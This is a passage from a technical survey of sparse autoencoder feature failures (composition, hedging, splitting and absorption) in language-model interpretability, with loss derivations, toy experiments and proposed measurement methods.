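| 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 200 | 10,000 |

If the dictionary has spare latents, even a slight sparsity penalty favours using them for combinations, because the reconstruction is equally good either way. If latents are scarce, using one for red triangles leaves one fewer for features that the dictionary doesn't represent yet.

We can work out which of the two lowers the loss more. Let red triangles appear on a share $p$ of inputs, and let a missing feature of strength 1, at right angles to the others, appear on a share $q$. With an L1 penalty of weight $\lambda$, each latent does best to fire slightly below the true strength, by $\lambda/2$. Adding a latent then lowers the average loss by

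$$q\left(1 - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2 \text{ for the missing feature,} \qquad p\left[(2-\sqrt{2})\lambda - \tfrac{\lambda^2}{4}\right] \text{ for the combination.}$$

At $\lambda = 0.1$, red triangles have to be about 16 times as common as the missing feature before a latent for the combination reduces the loss more than a latent for the missing feature. At $\lambda = 0.5$, they only have to be 2.4 times as common. Composition is therefore most likely in wide dictionaries under strong sparsity pressure, and it should affect common combinations first. With 100 equally common colours and 100 equally common shapes, each combination makes up only one in 10,000 coloured shapes, so a latent for it would reduce the loss very little.

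The SAE in Chanin and colleagues' synthetic experiment recovered four independent features perfectly because it had only four latents and the features could appear alone or in any mixture. It therefore had no spare latents to represent combinations.

The calculation assumes that colour and shape are always equally strong. If their strengths vary, a "red triangle" latent can reconstruct the two only in one fixed ratio. If the strengths vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a latent that reconstructs equal amounts of both leaves an eighth of the average squared length unexplained. A wider dictionary can reduce this error by using several "red triangle" latents, each for a different ratio.

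### Early arguments and a toy experiment

Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, argued against L1 training using an example with three features, two common and one rare. An SAE with three latents might use one for each common feature alone and one for the two together, leaving the rare feature out of the dictionary. The combined latent would also mislead anyone looking for the underlying features. Widening the SAE may not help, because the new latents can represent the two common features combined in other ratios.

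Till also proposed a different explanation for the splits that Bricken and colleagues attributed to clusters of similar features. Till suggested that the model may have one feature for "the" and another for mathematical prose, which the SAE combines into one latent. A wider SAE could then add a third feature, such as topology, to the combination, which would look like a finer split. Both explanations predict similar latents, so finding increasingly specific versions of "the" doesn't show which is correct.

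A month later, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) reported the first direct test in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*. They trained a small network to compress four features into two dimensions. The features came in two pairs, and each input contained exactly one feature from each pair, with all four combinations equally likely. The network stored the members of each pair as opposite directions, with the two pairs at right angles. The researchers then trained L1-penalized SAEs on the two-dimensional activations.

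Most of the SAEs learned the diagonals, which are the combinations. When both features in an input had the same strength, only one of the five training runs shown in detail found any of the original features. When the strengths varied independently, the SAEs learned the combinations even more cleanly. Changing the learning rate or the weight of the penalty did not reliably prevent the SAEs from learning combinations.

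The experiment with equal strengths was a poor test of composition. A commenter pointed out to Anders and colleagues that when strengths are equal, every activation lies on a diagonal, so the combinations are the natural directions of the data. Anders agreed that the SAE had not really learned composed features in that case.

The version with independent strengths is better evidence. If the strengths are uniform between 0 and 1, the average L1 penalty is 1 for the four original directions and about 0.94 for the diagonals, which also reconstruct every point. This small advantage comes entirely from L1, because almost every input still needs two active latents. A method that only counts active latents, such as TopK, would not favor the diagonals here.

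In a further version, 75% of inputs contained a single feature. The SAEs found the original features more often, but still not reliably. Under the same assumption about strengths, the original directions have a lower average penalty than the diagonals, 0.63 against 0.77. Runs that still ended on the diagonals had therefore reached a solution with a higher training loss than the original directions would have given. Another commenter suspected that training got stuck easily because there were so few dimensions, and Anders and colleagues reported early signs that the problem was smaller with larger dictionaries.

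The researchers also tried Till's suggestion of adding a penalty on the cosine similarity between decoder directions. It didn't help, because the four diagonals are exactly as far apart as the four original directions. When they penalised the absolute similarity, some latents collapsed onto the same direction. The result is weak evidence about larger dictionaries, where combinations that share a part do have similar directions.

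The experiment uses two pairs of features, so an SAE needs four latents whether it represents each feature separately or each combination of one feature from each pair. This leaves out the main drawback of composition, which is the extra width that combinations can require. The experiment shows that a sparsity penalty can keep an SAE from learning the features that generated the data, but it doesn't show how often this happens when combinations require more latents.

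### Combinations that the model makes itself

The model itself may also need to represent combinations of features. If it represented a picture only by adding up directions for individual colors and shapes, a red triangle beside a blue circle would have the same representation as a blue triangle beside a red circle. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) surveys ways a network could record which features belong together.

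One way is to multiply the two feature vectors and compress the result back into the layer. If $v_i$ and $v_j$ are feature directions and $\pi$ is the compression, the pair gets the direction

$$\pi(v_i v_j^{\top})$$

so $m$ features give rise to as many as $m^2$ directions for pairs. Another way is to pass one of the vectors through a matrix $A$ before adding it, as in $x + Ay$. A feature then has two directions, $v_i$ and $Av_i$, depending on its role. A dictionary would find both, and a user might take them for different concepts. Wattenberg and Viégas consider this addition easier to reconcile with how transformers work, and report mixed evidence on whether real networks use products.

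They suggest that such mechanisms may produce some of the latents that Bricken and colleagues found. Their dictionary had one latent for prepositions in scientific and statistical text and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry, but none for English prepositions in general. Later work, including the paper by Leask and colleagues, cites Wattenberg and Viégas to support the claim that the sparsity penalty causes composition. However, Wattenberg and Viégas's argument is about how the model represents pairs, and they describe it as conjectural.

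The two explanations predict different decoder directions for a red-triangle latent. If the SAE combined the two features to increase sparsity, the latent should point along the sum of the red and triangle directions. If the model itself computed the combination, by multiplying the features and then compressing the result at random, the direction would be nearly orthogonal to both. The two can occur together if the activation for a red triangle contains the colour, the shape and a component specific to the pair.

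### Checking a suspected combination with labels

If someone suspects a particular combination and has labelled inputs for its parts, the k-sparse probe used for splitting is a good start. In the dictionary with nine latents, "red" is spread over three. If the colours and shapes are equally common, the best probe for "red" has an F1 of 0.5 with one latent, 0.8 with two and 1 with three, so the splitting test would count three parts. To recognise composition, one must also probe for the other property, here "triangle". The "red triangle" latent will appear among the parts of both "red" and "triangle", whereas a comma latent is a part of "punctuation mark" but not of a second, unrelated concept.

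The labels have to name the parts, because labels for combinations can make a dictionary of composed latents look better than one of separate latents. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) discusses attributes such as "yellow head", "yellow crown" and "yellow throat". If each attribute must match a single latent, a latent for "yellow" may match all three and appear to mix several concepts. The same latent is a sensible shared part if an attribute can match several latents. The paper calls this second, harmless case, in which separate latents together express an attribute, "feature composition".

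### Meta-SAEs

Leask and colleagues developed a test that needs no suspected combination. They trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. If many latents are combinations of a smaller set of parts, the meta-SAE should recover the parts. The procedure was as follows:

1. Take an SAE trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and collect its 49,152 decoder directions. Each direction is one training example for the meta-SAE.
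2. Train a BatchTopK SAE with 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, to reconstruct these directions with about four active meta-latents each. Because there are so few examples, training goes through them 2,000 times.
3. For each original latent, list the active meta-latents.
4. Have a language model, GPT-4o-mini, describe each original latent from text on which it fires. Then have it describe each meta-latent from what the original latents that use it have in common.
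5. Show GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of one latent's meta-latents, and ask which of five latents they belong to.

GPT-4o-mini chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected by chance. The best-known example is a latent for Albert Einstein, which broke down into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words that start with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system broke down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

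The multiple-choice test is fairly easy because the four wrong answers were random latents. Someone who knows only that the answer involves science and Germany can rule out most latents in a dictionary. The score shows that the meta-latents relate to the right topic, but the "Californian cities" example shows that a related concept need not be part of the latent's meaning.

Einstein also differs from a red triangle in that colour and shape can vary independently, while Einstein is always a scientist and always famous. A latent for Einstein that includes the "scientist" direction resembles a comma latent that includes the punctuation direction. The Einstein latent may be a product of splitting or absorption, and the meta-SAE would find the shared part in either case. Keeping only the parts would not be enough, since "famous German scientist" also describes Max Planck.

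The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance in the decoder directions, much more than it would if the directions were unrelated. In GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions, the best four of 2,304 random directions capture only about 5% of another random direction. The latents therefore share parts, but the meta-SAE may not have found the right ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) showed that an SAE can explain most of the variance and still miss most of the features. The remaining 45% could be specific to each latent or consist of shared parts that the meta-SAE missed.

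Leask and colleagues found that many meta-latents closely resemble latents of a narrower, ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents, trained on the model's activations rather than on decoder directions. When they replaced each meta-latent's direction with that of the most similar ordinary latent and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. This is some independent evidence that the parts a meta-SAE finds are not peculiar to it. They may still not be the smallest parts, because a meta-SAE trains under the same kind of sparsity limit and can compose features itself. A meta-SAE with as many meta-latents as there are original latents could copy each one, and the test would then find no combinations.

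### Average maximum cosine similarity

A cheaper test looks only at the angles between decoder directions. For each latent, one finds the other latent whose direction is most similar and records the cosine similarity. With $N$ latents and decoder directions $d_i$, the score is the average:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j \neq i} \cos(d_i, d_j)$$

Bussmann and colleagues use this as a measure of composition, and *Tree SAE* uses a composition score drawn from the same work. In the coloured-shape example, the dictionary with six latents scores 0 because all its directions are at right angles. The dictionary with nine latents scores 0.5 because combinations such as "red triangle" and "red circle" share one of their two parts. If a dictionary keeps the six separate latents and adds only "red triangle", the new latent has a similarity of 0.71 with both "red" and "triangle", and the score,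 averaged over all seven latents, is 0.30.

A real dictionary can't score 0, because it has more latents than dimensions. For 24,576 random directions in 768 dimensions, the average is about 0.15, so the score means little without a random baseline of the same size. A commenter on Till's post made this comparison for an SAE trained on layer 10 of GPT-2 Small and found its latents much closer together than random directions. The difference remained for the tenth and hundredth most similar latents, so it isn't due to a few near-duplicates.

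The score can't distinguish composition from feature splitting, because split latents, such as those for commas and periods, also share a direction. It is most useful for comparing SAEs of the same width and L0 on the same layer, and for finding pairs of latents worth examining.

### What a causal test would look like

The meta-SAE and the cosine score analyse only the decoder's weights, not the activations on which a latent fires, and they don't show whether changing a latent affects the model's behaviour. Shi and colleagues rank claims about features by strength, and the strongest require intervening on the feature and measuring how behaviour changes.

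Bussmann and colleagues use an existing benchmark called spurious correlation removal. A classifier learns to recognise professions from biased data in which, for example, every nurse is a woman. The tester then sets the gender latents to zero and measures whether the classifier gets better at recognising the profession. If the dictionary has a latent for "female nurse", the tester can't remove the gender without removing the profession. The test therefore detects a practical problem that composition causes, but it measures the effect on a classifier trained for the purpose, not on the language model's own output.

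For the model itself, one could compare a composed latent with the sum of its parts:

1. Train probes for "red" and "triangle" on inputs where the two vary independently, and confirm that adding or removing each probe's direction changes the model's output as expected.
2. Express the decoder direction of the "red triangle" latent as an amount of red, an amount of triangle and a remainder at right angles to both.
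3. On inputs with neither property, add the full latent direction, then only the red and triangle parts, and compare the outputs.
4. Add the remainder alone, and compare its effect with that of random directions of the same length.
5. On red triangles, replace the red part with blue and check whether the model behaves as it does for a blue triangle.

If the parts together have the same effect as the full latent, and the remainder has no more effect than a random direction, the latent is only a sum, and separate latents would describe this layer better. If the remainder has a consistent effect specific to red triangles, the layer has a unit for the combination. An effect of red and triangle together that exceeds the sum of their separate effects isn't enough evidence of such a unit, because a later layer might combine them.

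A failed edit would be harder to interpret. Wattenberg and Viégas use a hypothetical transformer layer to show how the best direction for predicting a property could differ from the best one for controlling it. The layer copies information about the previous token into the current one, so a property such as toxicity has two directions, the original and the copy. A probe may detect only the copy, while the model's next word depends mostly on the original. One should try directions from probes trained at several token positions before concluding that a part has no effect.

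The meta-SAE researchers tried an informal version of such an edit on GPT-2 Small, whose dictionary had single latents for Tokyo and Paris. Swapping the Tokyo latent for the Paris latent changed the city's country, continent, language and currency together. When the researchers instead removed three of Tokyo's meta-latents and added a Paris meta-latent for features of words in Romance languages, the model favoured French as the language and the euro as the currency but still placed Tokyo in Japan. They had searched all combinations of the two cities' meta-latents for edits that worked, and one that moved Tokyo to France relied on a meta-latent for words containing "-us". Without a test on new cities, it is hard to tell whether the meta-latents correspond to parts that the model uses or the search found a few directions that happened to work for this pair.

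## Hedging: how narrow dictionaries mix correlated features, and how to measure it

Hedging is most likely when a dictionary has too few latents, unlike composition, which is most likely when it has more than it needs. Chanin and colleagues, who introduced the term "feature hedging", first demonstrated it in an SAE with a single latent.

### Experiments with a single latent

They generated data from two features whose directions, $u$ and $v$, are orthogonal unit vectors in a 50-dimensional space. Each input is the sum of the features present, so it is $0$, $u$, $v$ or $u+v$. Feature $u$ is present in 25% of inputs in every experiment, and only the frequency of $v$ changes. Ideally, the latent would represent $u$ and ignore $v$.

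| Relation between the features | $v$ present when $u$ is | $v$ present when $u$ is not | What the latent contains besides $u$ | Does a strong L1 penalty remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | Nothing | – |
| $u$ is the parent, $v$ the child | 20% | 0% | Some of $v$ | No |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | Some of $v$ | Yes |
| Negatively correlated | 10% | 20% | A negative amount of $v$ | No |

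With independent features, the latent was correct but the decoder bias was not. The bias should have been zero because the data had no constant baseline, but it pointed along $v$ with a length of 0.2, equal to the frequency of $v$. This bias lowers the average squared error from $v$ to 0.16, compared with 0.20 if the SAE ignores $v$. Chanin and colleagues describe the bias as a latent that is always on, so every other feature is in effect its child.

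In the parent and child experiment, the latent's cosine similarity with $v$ was about a quarter of its similarity with $u$, in both the encoder and the decoder. A stronger L1 penalty made no difference, because the child never appears without the parent. A latent whose encoder includes some of the child therefore fires on the same inputs as one that responds only to the parent.

When $u$ and $v$ were positively correlated, the result depended on the strength of the L1 penalty. At an L1 weight of 0.001 the latent included some of $v$, and at 0.1 it represented $u$ alone. Chanin and colleagues explain that $v$ sometimes occurs without $u$ here, so a latent that responds to both fires on more inputs, which the penalty discourages. The penalty prevents mixing only if it is strong enough and the correlation is weak enough.

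A strong penalty doesn't help with negative correlation, because a negative amount of $v$ in the encoder never makes the latent fire more often.

As a control, Chanin and colleagues repeated the two correlated experiments with two latents. For the positive correlation, they kept the L1 weight at 0.001, the value that had produced hedging. Both SAEs recovered both features perfectly, so the mixing depends on the missing latent, and correlation alone isn't enough to cause it. This control doesn't work for parent and child features, because adding a second latent there leads to absorption.

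### What sets the sign and size of the mixture

A short calculation explains most of these results. Leave out the sparsity penalty, and suppose the latent fires at strength 1 whenever $u$ is present and stays off otherwise. When it is off, the SAE's output is just the decoder bias. The squared error is smallest if the bias contains the average amount of $v$ on those inputs, which is $P(v \mid \text{no } u)$. When the latent is on, it and the bias together should supply $u$ and the average amount of $v$ on inputs with $u$, which is $P(v \mid u)$. The latent's best contribution is therefore

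$$u + \left[P(v \mid u) - P(v \mid \text{no } u)\right] v$$

The bracketed term is 0 for the independent features, 0.2 for parent and child, 0.1 for the positive correlation and −0.1 for the negative correlation. With the negative correlation, the bias adds $0.2v$ to every output. That is too much when $u$ is present, so the latent subtracts $0.1v$.

The calculation doesn't predict that a strong L1 penalty removes the positive mixture. A latent that fires only when $u$ is present could keep some of $v$ in its decoder direction with almost no extra activity. The removal was observed in one small experiment and may not carry over to larger SAEs.

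The bracket also shows which missing features matter most. Suppose December comes up in 30% of texts about Christmas and in 1% of all others. The Christmas latent then includes 0.29 of the December feature, even though December is rare overall. Negative components have a much smaller maximum size, because their magnitude can't exceed the missing feature's frequency on inputs without $u$. If a feature is present on one in a thousand of those inputs, its component can't go below −0.001. By this reasoning, negative hedging can be large only for common features, which are usually the first to get their own latents.

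### Deriving the parent and child case

The calculation above held the latent's activations fixed. The parent-and-child case still has an exact solution when the encoder can also mix features.

Take a tied SAE, in which the latent's encoder and decoder directions are the same vector $d$, of length 1, and leave out the biases. On input $a$ the latent fires at strength $d \cdot a$, as long as this is positive, and the reconstruction is $(d \cdot a)\,d$. The squared error is then $\lVert a \rVert^2 - (d \cdot a)^2$, and its average is

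$$\mathbb{E}\lVert a \rVert^2 - d^{\top} M d, \qquad M = \mathbb{E}[a a^{\top}]$$

The first term doesn't depend on $d$, so the best $d$ maximizes $d^{\top} M d$. That direction is the leading eigenvector of the second-moment matrix $M$, which records how often each feature is present and how often features occur together.

In the experiment, the parent is present alone on 20% of inputs and with the child on 5%. Written in terms of $u$ and $v$, the matrix is

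$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0.05 \\ 0.05 & 0.05 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its largest eigenvalue is 0.262, and the corresponding eigenvector points along $u + 0.24v$, which agrees with the "about a quarter" that Chanin and colleagues observed. The average of $\lVert a \rVert^2$ is 0.30, so the error is $0.30 - 0.262 = 0.038$, compared with 0.050 for a latent that represents only the parent. If the SAE can also use its decoder bias, the best ratio of $v$ to $u$ is 0.25.

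The errors on each kind of input show where the improvement comes from:

| Input | Share of inputs | Squared error with $d$ along $u$ | Squared error with $d$ along $u + 0.24v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent alone | 20% | 0 | 0.05 |
| Parent and child | 5% | 1 | 0.55 |
| Average over all inputs | | 0.050 | 0.038 |

The mixed latent makes a small error on common inputs to avoid a large one on rarer inputs, much as someone hedges a bet. This lowers the loss because squaring the error gives large errors extra weight. If the loss used the unsquared length of the error, it would be 0.083 for the mixed latent and 0.050 for the pure one. In an earlier post on hedging, Chanin and colleagues compared the two kinds of loss with the parent active alone on 35% of inputs and both features active on 20%. The squared loss was lowest for a mixture, and the unsquared loss was lowest for the pure parent. When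 the child was active most of the time the parent was, both losses were lowest near an equal mixture.

For other frequencies, let $r$ be the amount of child per unit of parent in the best latent. The eigenvector condition then becomes

$$r^2 + \frac{P(\text{parent alone})}{P(\text{both})}\, r = 1$$

which is equivalent to an equation in the earlier post. The ratio $r$ is zero only if the child never occurs. It is 0.30 if the parent occurs alone on 30% of inputs and with the child on 10%, and 0.85 if these frequencies are swapped. Chanin and colleagues plotted the loss for both of these cases, and an L1 weight of 0.1 left the minimum where it was. A child present on 1% of the parent's inputs gives a ratio of only 0.01, and mixing it in lowers the error by about 1%.

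The eigenvector shortcut works because the latent fires on every nonzero input, so the ReLU never sets anything to zero. It fails when $v$ can occur alone, because the latent should stay off on those inputs and leave $v$ to the bias. For the independent features, the leading eigenvector is $u + 0.62v$, although the trained latent contained no $v$. For the negatively correlated features, it is $u + 0.30v$, where the coefficient of $v$ has the wrong sign.

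### From two features to many

The earlier post also includes a larger experiment with 20 features and an SAE with five latents. Five features were present on about 25% of inputs and uncorrelated with one another. The other 15 were present on about 10%, with random correlations. The SAE mainly learned the five common features, but it mixed parts of the others into both the encoder and the decoder. The mixing became much stronger when Chanin and colleagues raised the frequency of the less common features to 15%.

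Many small components can add up. If 100 missing features, all at right angles, each contribute 0.05 to a latent, its cosine similarity with its own feature falls to 0.89. The latent would look noisy, with no single component standing out, and steering with it would also push the model slightly in 100 unrelated directions.

Chanin and colleagues expect hedging in nearly every SAE trained on a language model, because even very wide SAEs seem to miss features and almost every feature is correlated with another. They also suspect hedging is one reason SAEs do worse than simple probes at detecting concepts, but they don't test this directly.

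### How to measure hedging degree

Since a language model's true features are unknown, Chanin and colleagues look at what happens when a dictionary grows. If a missing feature gets its own latent, the old latents no longer need to cover for it, and their decoder directions should shift along the new latent's direction. They turn this into a score, the hedging degree, as follows:

1. Train an SAE with $L$ latents on 250 million tokens of text.
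2. Make a copy and add $N = 64$ latents to it. Each starts in a random direction, with the same encoder and decoder direction.
3. Train both versions on the same further 250 million tokens, so that differences between them come from the added latents.
4. Scale all decoder directions to length 1. For each old latent $i$, subtract its direction in the original version from its direction in the extended one. The result is the shift $\delta_i$.
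5. Project the shift onto the space spanned by the new latents' decoder directions, and measure the length of the projection.
6. Do the same with 64 random directions, subtract the second length from the first, and average over the old latents.

As a formula:

$$h = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big(\lVert P_{\text{new}}\,\delta_i \rVert - \lVert P_{\text{rand}}\,\delta_i \rVert\Big)$$

Here $P_{\text{new}}$ and $P_{\text{rand}}$ are the projections onto the new and the random directions. A score above zero means the old latents shifted more along the new directions than along the random ones.

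The new latents must keep firing long enough to learn. Under a strong L1 penalty, most soon stopped, so Chanin and colleagues restarted the penalty at a lower value and raised it gradually. BatchTopK SAEs didn't need this because their loss includes a term that keeps latents active.

The score uses decoder directions to exclude absorption. If the new latent represents a child of an old latent's feature, absorption changes only the old latent's encoder, so a shift in the decoder points to hedging.

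This argument assumes the new latent is the child. If it is the parent, the old latents may be specific ones, such as those for commas and periods, whose decoder directions include the general punctuation direction. If the new latent takes over that direction, the old latents also shift along it. The score then counts this as hedging, although a user would more naturally call it splitting.

In the parent and child example, the mixed latent, scaled to length 1, has a component of 0.23 along the child. If the child gets its own latent and the mixture disappears, the old latent shifts by about 0.23 along the new one. But if the new latent absorbs the parent and points along $u + v$, the projection of the same shift onto it is only 0.14. Absorption by the new latents can therefore hide some of the hedging in the old ones.

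Widening a dictionary can also help show whether a Christmas latent leans towards December because of hedging or because the model's own Christmas direction does. If the wider dictionary has a new December latent, the part of the lean due to hedging should disappear and the rest should remain.

### Results on two language models

Chanin and colleagues trained most of their SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, roughly the middle of the model. They checked the results on a second model, Llama 3.2 1B, mostly at layer 7.

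Dictionary width had by far the largest effect on the hedging degree. Across widths from 128 to 65,536 latents, the hedging degree fell as the dictionaries grew, but no SAE reached zero. It was much higher at 4,096 latents and below. This suggests a problem for Matryoshka SAEs, whose first latents have to work as a very narrow dictionary and therefore hedge more.

L0 affected the score much less than width did. Between an L0 of about 5 and 200, the score rose somewhat for BatchTopK SAEs at the lowest values. The layer had no large effect either.

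BatchTopK SAEs scored higher than L1 SAEs. Chanin and colleagues suggest that the L1 penalty removes some of the mixing between positively correlated features, as in the experiment with one latent. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, may also explain part of the difference. It was 0.0003 for the BatchTopK SAEs and 0.00007 for the L1 SAEs. Latents that move further can drift further apart in the two versions, which raises the score even if they contain the same mixture.

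The earlier post reports a related test on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. An L1 SAE began with 64 latents and gained 64 more at a time until it had 512. Chanin and colleagues trained every size on the same 600 million tokens in total. About 40–50% of the old latents' shift was in the space spanned by the new latents, compared with about 2% for 64 random directions. The share fell as the SAE grew. This share doesn't depend on how far the latents moved, so it is clearer evidence than the hedging degree. But the test covers only very narrow dictionaries, where hedging should be at its worst.

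### A new latent for CSS files

To see what such a shift looks like, Chanin and colleagues added one latent to an L1 SAE with 8,192 latents, again on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They then trained the SAE with and without the new latent for another 250 million tokens. The new latent came to fire on HTML code that references CSS files, which set the appearance of web pages.

They then looked for the old latent whose component along the new latent's direction had shrunk the most. It was latent 3094, which fires on "rel", an HTML attribute that states how a linked file relates to the page. Web pages use "rel" mainly to link CSS files, but also to link other kinds of files. Before the extension, the "rel" latent seems to have contained some of the CSS feature, as we would expect from hedging.

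If the shifts were only noise, the latent with the largest loss would be unlikely to be about linking CSS files. Chanin and colleagues call the relation between the two features hierarchical, with CSS files as one type of thing that "rel" can link. This may not be strictly true, because the path of a CSS file can also appear without the attribute, but hedging requires only a correlation. This is a single example, which they chose because it had the largest loss, and they didn't test whether the CSS component affected how useful the latent was for detection or steering.

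### Limits of the score

Measuring the hedging degree requires training two versions for 250 million tokens each, which is twice as much training as the original SAE took. It also requires access to the model and a training setup close to the original, which someone who has downloaded a finished dictionary may not have. The published measurements stop at 65,536 latents and models with about 2 billion parameters, so they don't show how much hedging occurs with wider dictionaries or larger models.

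The score also depends on how many latents one adds, so scores are comparable only if that number is the same. For a BatchTopK SAE with 8,192 latents, the score kept rising until about 250 new latents had been added. Chanin and colleagues chose to add 64 because it is small compared with the 2,304 dimensions of the activations but large enough to average out the quirks of individual latents.

Even then, comparisons between widths are difficult. Adding 64 latents enlarges a dictionary of 128 by 50%, but one of 65,536 by only about 0.1%. Suppose each new latent removes a hedged component from ten old ones. In the wide dictionary this affects at most 640 latents, less than 1% of the total, so the score averaged over all old latents is close to zero even if those 640 hedged badly. This dilution could explain part of the fall in the score with width. The experiments with one and two latents give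 separate reasons to expect less hedging in wider dictionaries, but the scores don't show how quickly it declines. Adding latents in proportion to the width, or reporting the score only for old latents related to the new ones, could reduce the problem.

A score above zero doesn't prove hedging either. The formula uses the length of the projection, so a shift towards a new latent counts as much as a shift away from it. Random directions are also a weak baseline, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and both the new latents and the ordinary drift of the old ones may tend towards the high-variance directions. Projecting the shift onto existing latents that fire about as often as the new ones would be a stricter comparison.

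A score that needs no further training would be far more practical. In the earlier post, Chanin and colleagues considered the length of the decoder bias, since the bias takes up missing features in small experiments and so should shrink as the dictionary grows. In their growing SAE, it shrank until there were about 2,000–4,000 latents, then grew again as they widened the SAE to about 131,000. In Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 to a million latents, it generally shrank with width, but it was also much shorter at low L0. They had no good explanation for the effect of L0 and couldn't turn the length of the bias into a score.

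### Later evidence and a conflicting use of the term

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tests narrow dictionaries on a much larger synthetic dataset than the hedging paper used. Its activations have 768 dimensions and are generated from 16,384 features, many of them correlated or arranged in hierarchies. The paper recommends testing SAEs with only 4,096 latents on these data, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than there are features.

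With stronger correlations, the SAEs explained more of the variance, but their latents became slightly worse at detecting individual features. Hedging would produce both effects, because mixing correlated features improves the reconstruction but makes the latents less accurate. The best SAEs reached an average F1 score of about 0.88, while linear probes for the 4,096 most common features reached 0.974. The features are separate by construction, so the gap can't be due to a model that merges them. But hedging may explain only part of the gap, since absorption and interference between features can also occur in this data.

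Even a dictionary with a latent for every feature can mix features if its L0 is too low. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) regard this as another version of hedging.

In *HiPACE*, a later study of absorption, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use "hedging" in a different sense, to mean a mismatch between a latent's encoder and decoder directions. They found a median cosine similarity of 0.94 between the two directions in SAEs for Pythia-160m, a small open language model, and concluded that hedging didn't explain their results. But hedging in the original sense mixes the missing feature into both directions in roughly equal amounts. In the tied example above, the encoder and decoder have a cosine similarity of exactly 1, although the latent contains 0.24 of the child for each unit of the parent. A high similarity therefore doesn't rule out hedging, and a mismatch is more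 typical of absorption.

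## Telling the failures apart in a trained dictionary

A faulty latent usually misses inputs it should fire on, fires on inputs it should ignore, or has a decoder direction that leans towards another concept. Several failures can produce each of these symptoms, and those failures call for different remedies. For example, widening a dictionary reduces hedging but tends to make the other three failures worse.

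| | Splitting | Composition | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term of the loss behind it | Reconstruction favours the specific latents, and sparsity removes the general one | Sparsity | Reconstruction | Sparsity |
| Relation it needs | A parent with several children | Features that often occur together, even if independent | Any correlation, positive or negative | A parent and a child, or nearly so |
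| Features with their own latent | The children | The combination, and sometimes the parts | One of the two | Both |
| Are encoder and decoder distorted alike? | Not necessarily | Usually | Yes | No |
| How the firing errs | Each latent covers only part of the concept | Fires only when all the parts are present | Too strong or too weak when the missing feature is present, with some false alarms | Silent or weak when the child is present |
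| Trend as width grows | More | More | Less | More |

The last two columns follow a comparison in the hedging paper by Chanin and colleagues, with one change. That paper lists a hierarchy as a requirement for absorption, but an experiment in their earlier absorption paper suggests that a near-hierarchy is enough. In that experiment, the child feature occurred with its parent 95% of the time and alone 5% of the time. The parent's latent fired at 1.00 when the parent was alone and at 0.67 when the child was also present.

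### The vectors behind each failure

Let $u$ be the direction of a parent feature and $v$ that of its child, both of length 1 and at right angles. The outcomes then look like this:

| Outcome | Latent | Encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recovery | Parent | $u$ | $u$ |
| | Child | $v$ | $v$ |
| Hedging | Parent | $u + rv$ | $u + rv$ |
| | Child | none | none |
| Absorption | Parent | $u - \delta v$ | $u$ |
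| | Child | $v$ | $v + \delta u$ |
| Full splitting | Parent | none | none |
| | Child | $v$ | $v + u$ |

In the hedging example with one latent, $r$ was 0.24. The number $\delta$ runs from 0, no absorption, to 1, full absorption.

Full splitting and full absorption leave the child with exactly the same latent. They differ only in whether the parent still has one.

Besides the encoders in the table, a child's latent can use the encoder $u + v$ with a bias of −1, which gives 1 when both features are present and 0 when only the parent is. Its encoder and decoder then point the same way, even under full absorption. The parent's latent is a better place to look for asymmetry, because it must stay inactive on the child's inputs while its decoder remains $u$.

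A composed latent such as "red triangle" can have the same form, so the weights alone can't always distinguish composition from absorption. You can distinguish them by checking in the data whether one feature always comes with the other, since a comma is always a punctuation mark but a red thing need not be a triangle.

### Why absorption lowers the loss, and what the proof leaves open

Chanin and colleagues prove that moving from $\delta = 0$ to $\delta = 1$ always lowers the loss under an L1 penalty. They assume a ReLU encoder without biases and inputs that contain the parent alone, the parent and child together, or neither.

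- On the parent alone, the parent's latent fires at 1 and the child's at 0, so the output is $u$.
- On both, the parent's latent fires at $(u - \delta v)\cdot(u + v) = 1 - \delta$ and the child's at 1. The output is $(1-\delta)u + (v + \delta u) = u + v$.

The reconstruction is therefore perfect for every $\delta$, and the average penalty falls by $p_{11}\delta$, where $p_{11}$ is the probability that both features are present.

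The proof allows the child's decoder vector to grow longer, but the result doesn't depend on that. With unit-length decoders, the penalty on an input with both features is $(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which also falls as $\delta$ increases.

The proof does depend on the L1 penalty. If sparsity is measured only by the number of active latents, both latents count as active for every $\delta$ below 1, and the saving appears only at $\delta = 1$. The proof therefore doesn't show a gradual path to absorption for TopK or BatchTopK SAEs. These SAEs still absorb features. Chanin and colleagues found a clear case in a BatchTopK SAE trained on 12 synthetic features, where the parent was present on 40% of inputs and the child on 60% of those.

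The proof also assumes that features have a fixed strength. When the researchers let the parent's strength vary, the parent's latent fired weakly to correct the amount that the child's latent supplied. It fired at 0.22 when both features had strength 1 and stopped firing when the parent's strength fell to 0.75. They call this partial absorption, and a check that records only whether a latent fires would miss it.

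A small extension of the proof shows what happens if the child sometimes occurs alone, with probability $p_{01}$. On those inputs the child's latent wrongly writes back $\delta u$, which adds $p_{01}\delta^2$ to the average error. Within the same family of dictionaries, the best value is then

$$\delta = \frac{\lambda\, p_{11}}{2\,p_{01}}$$

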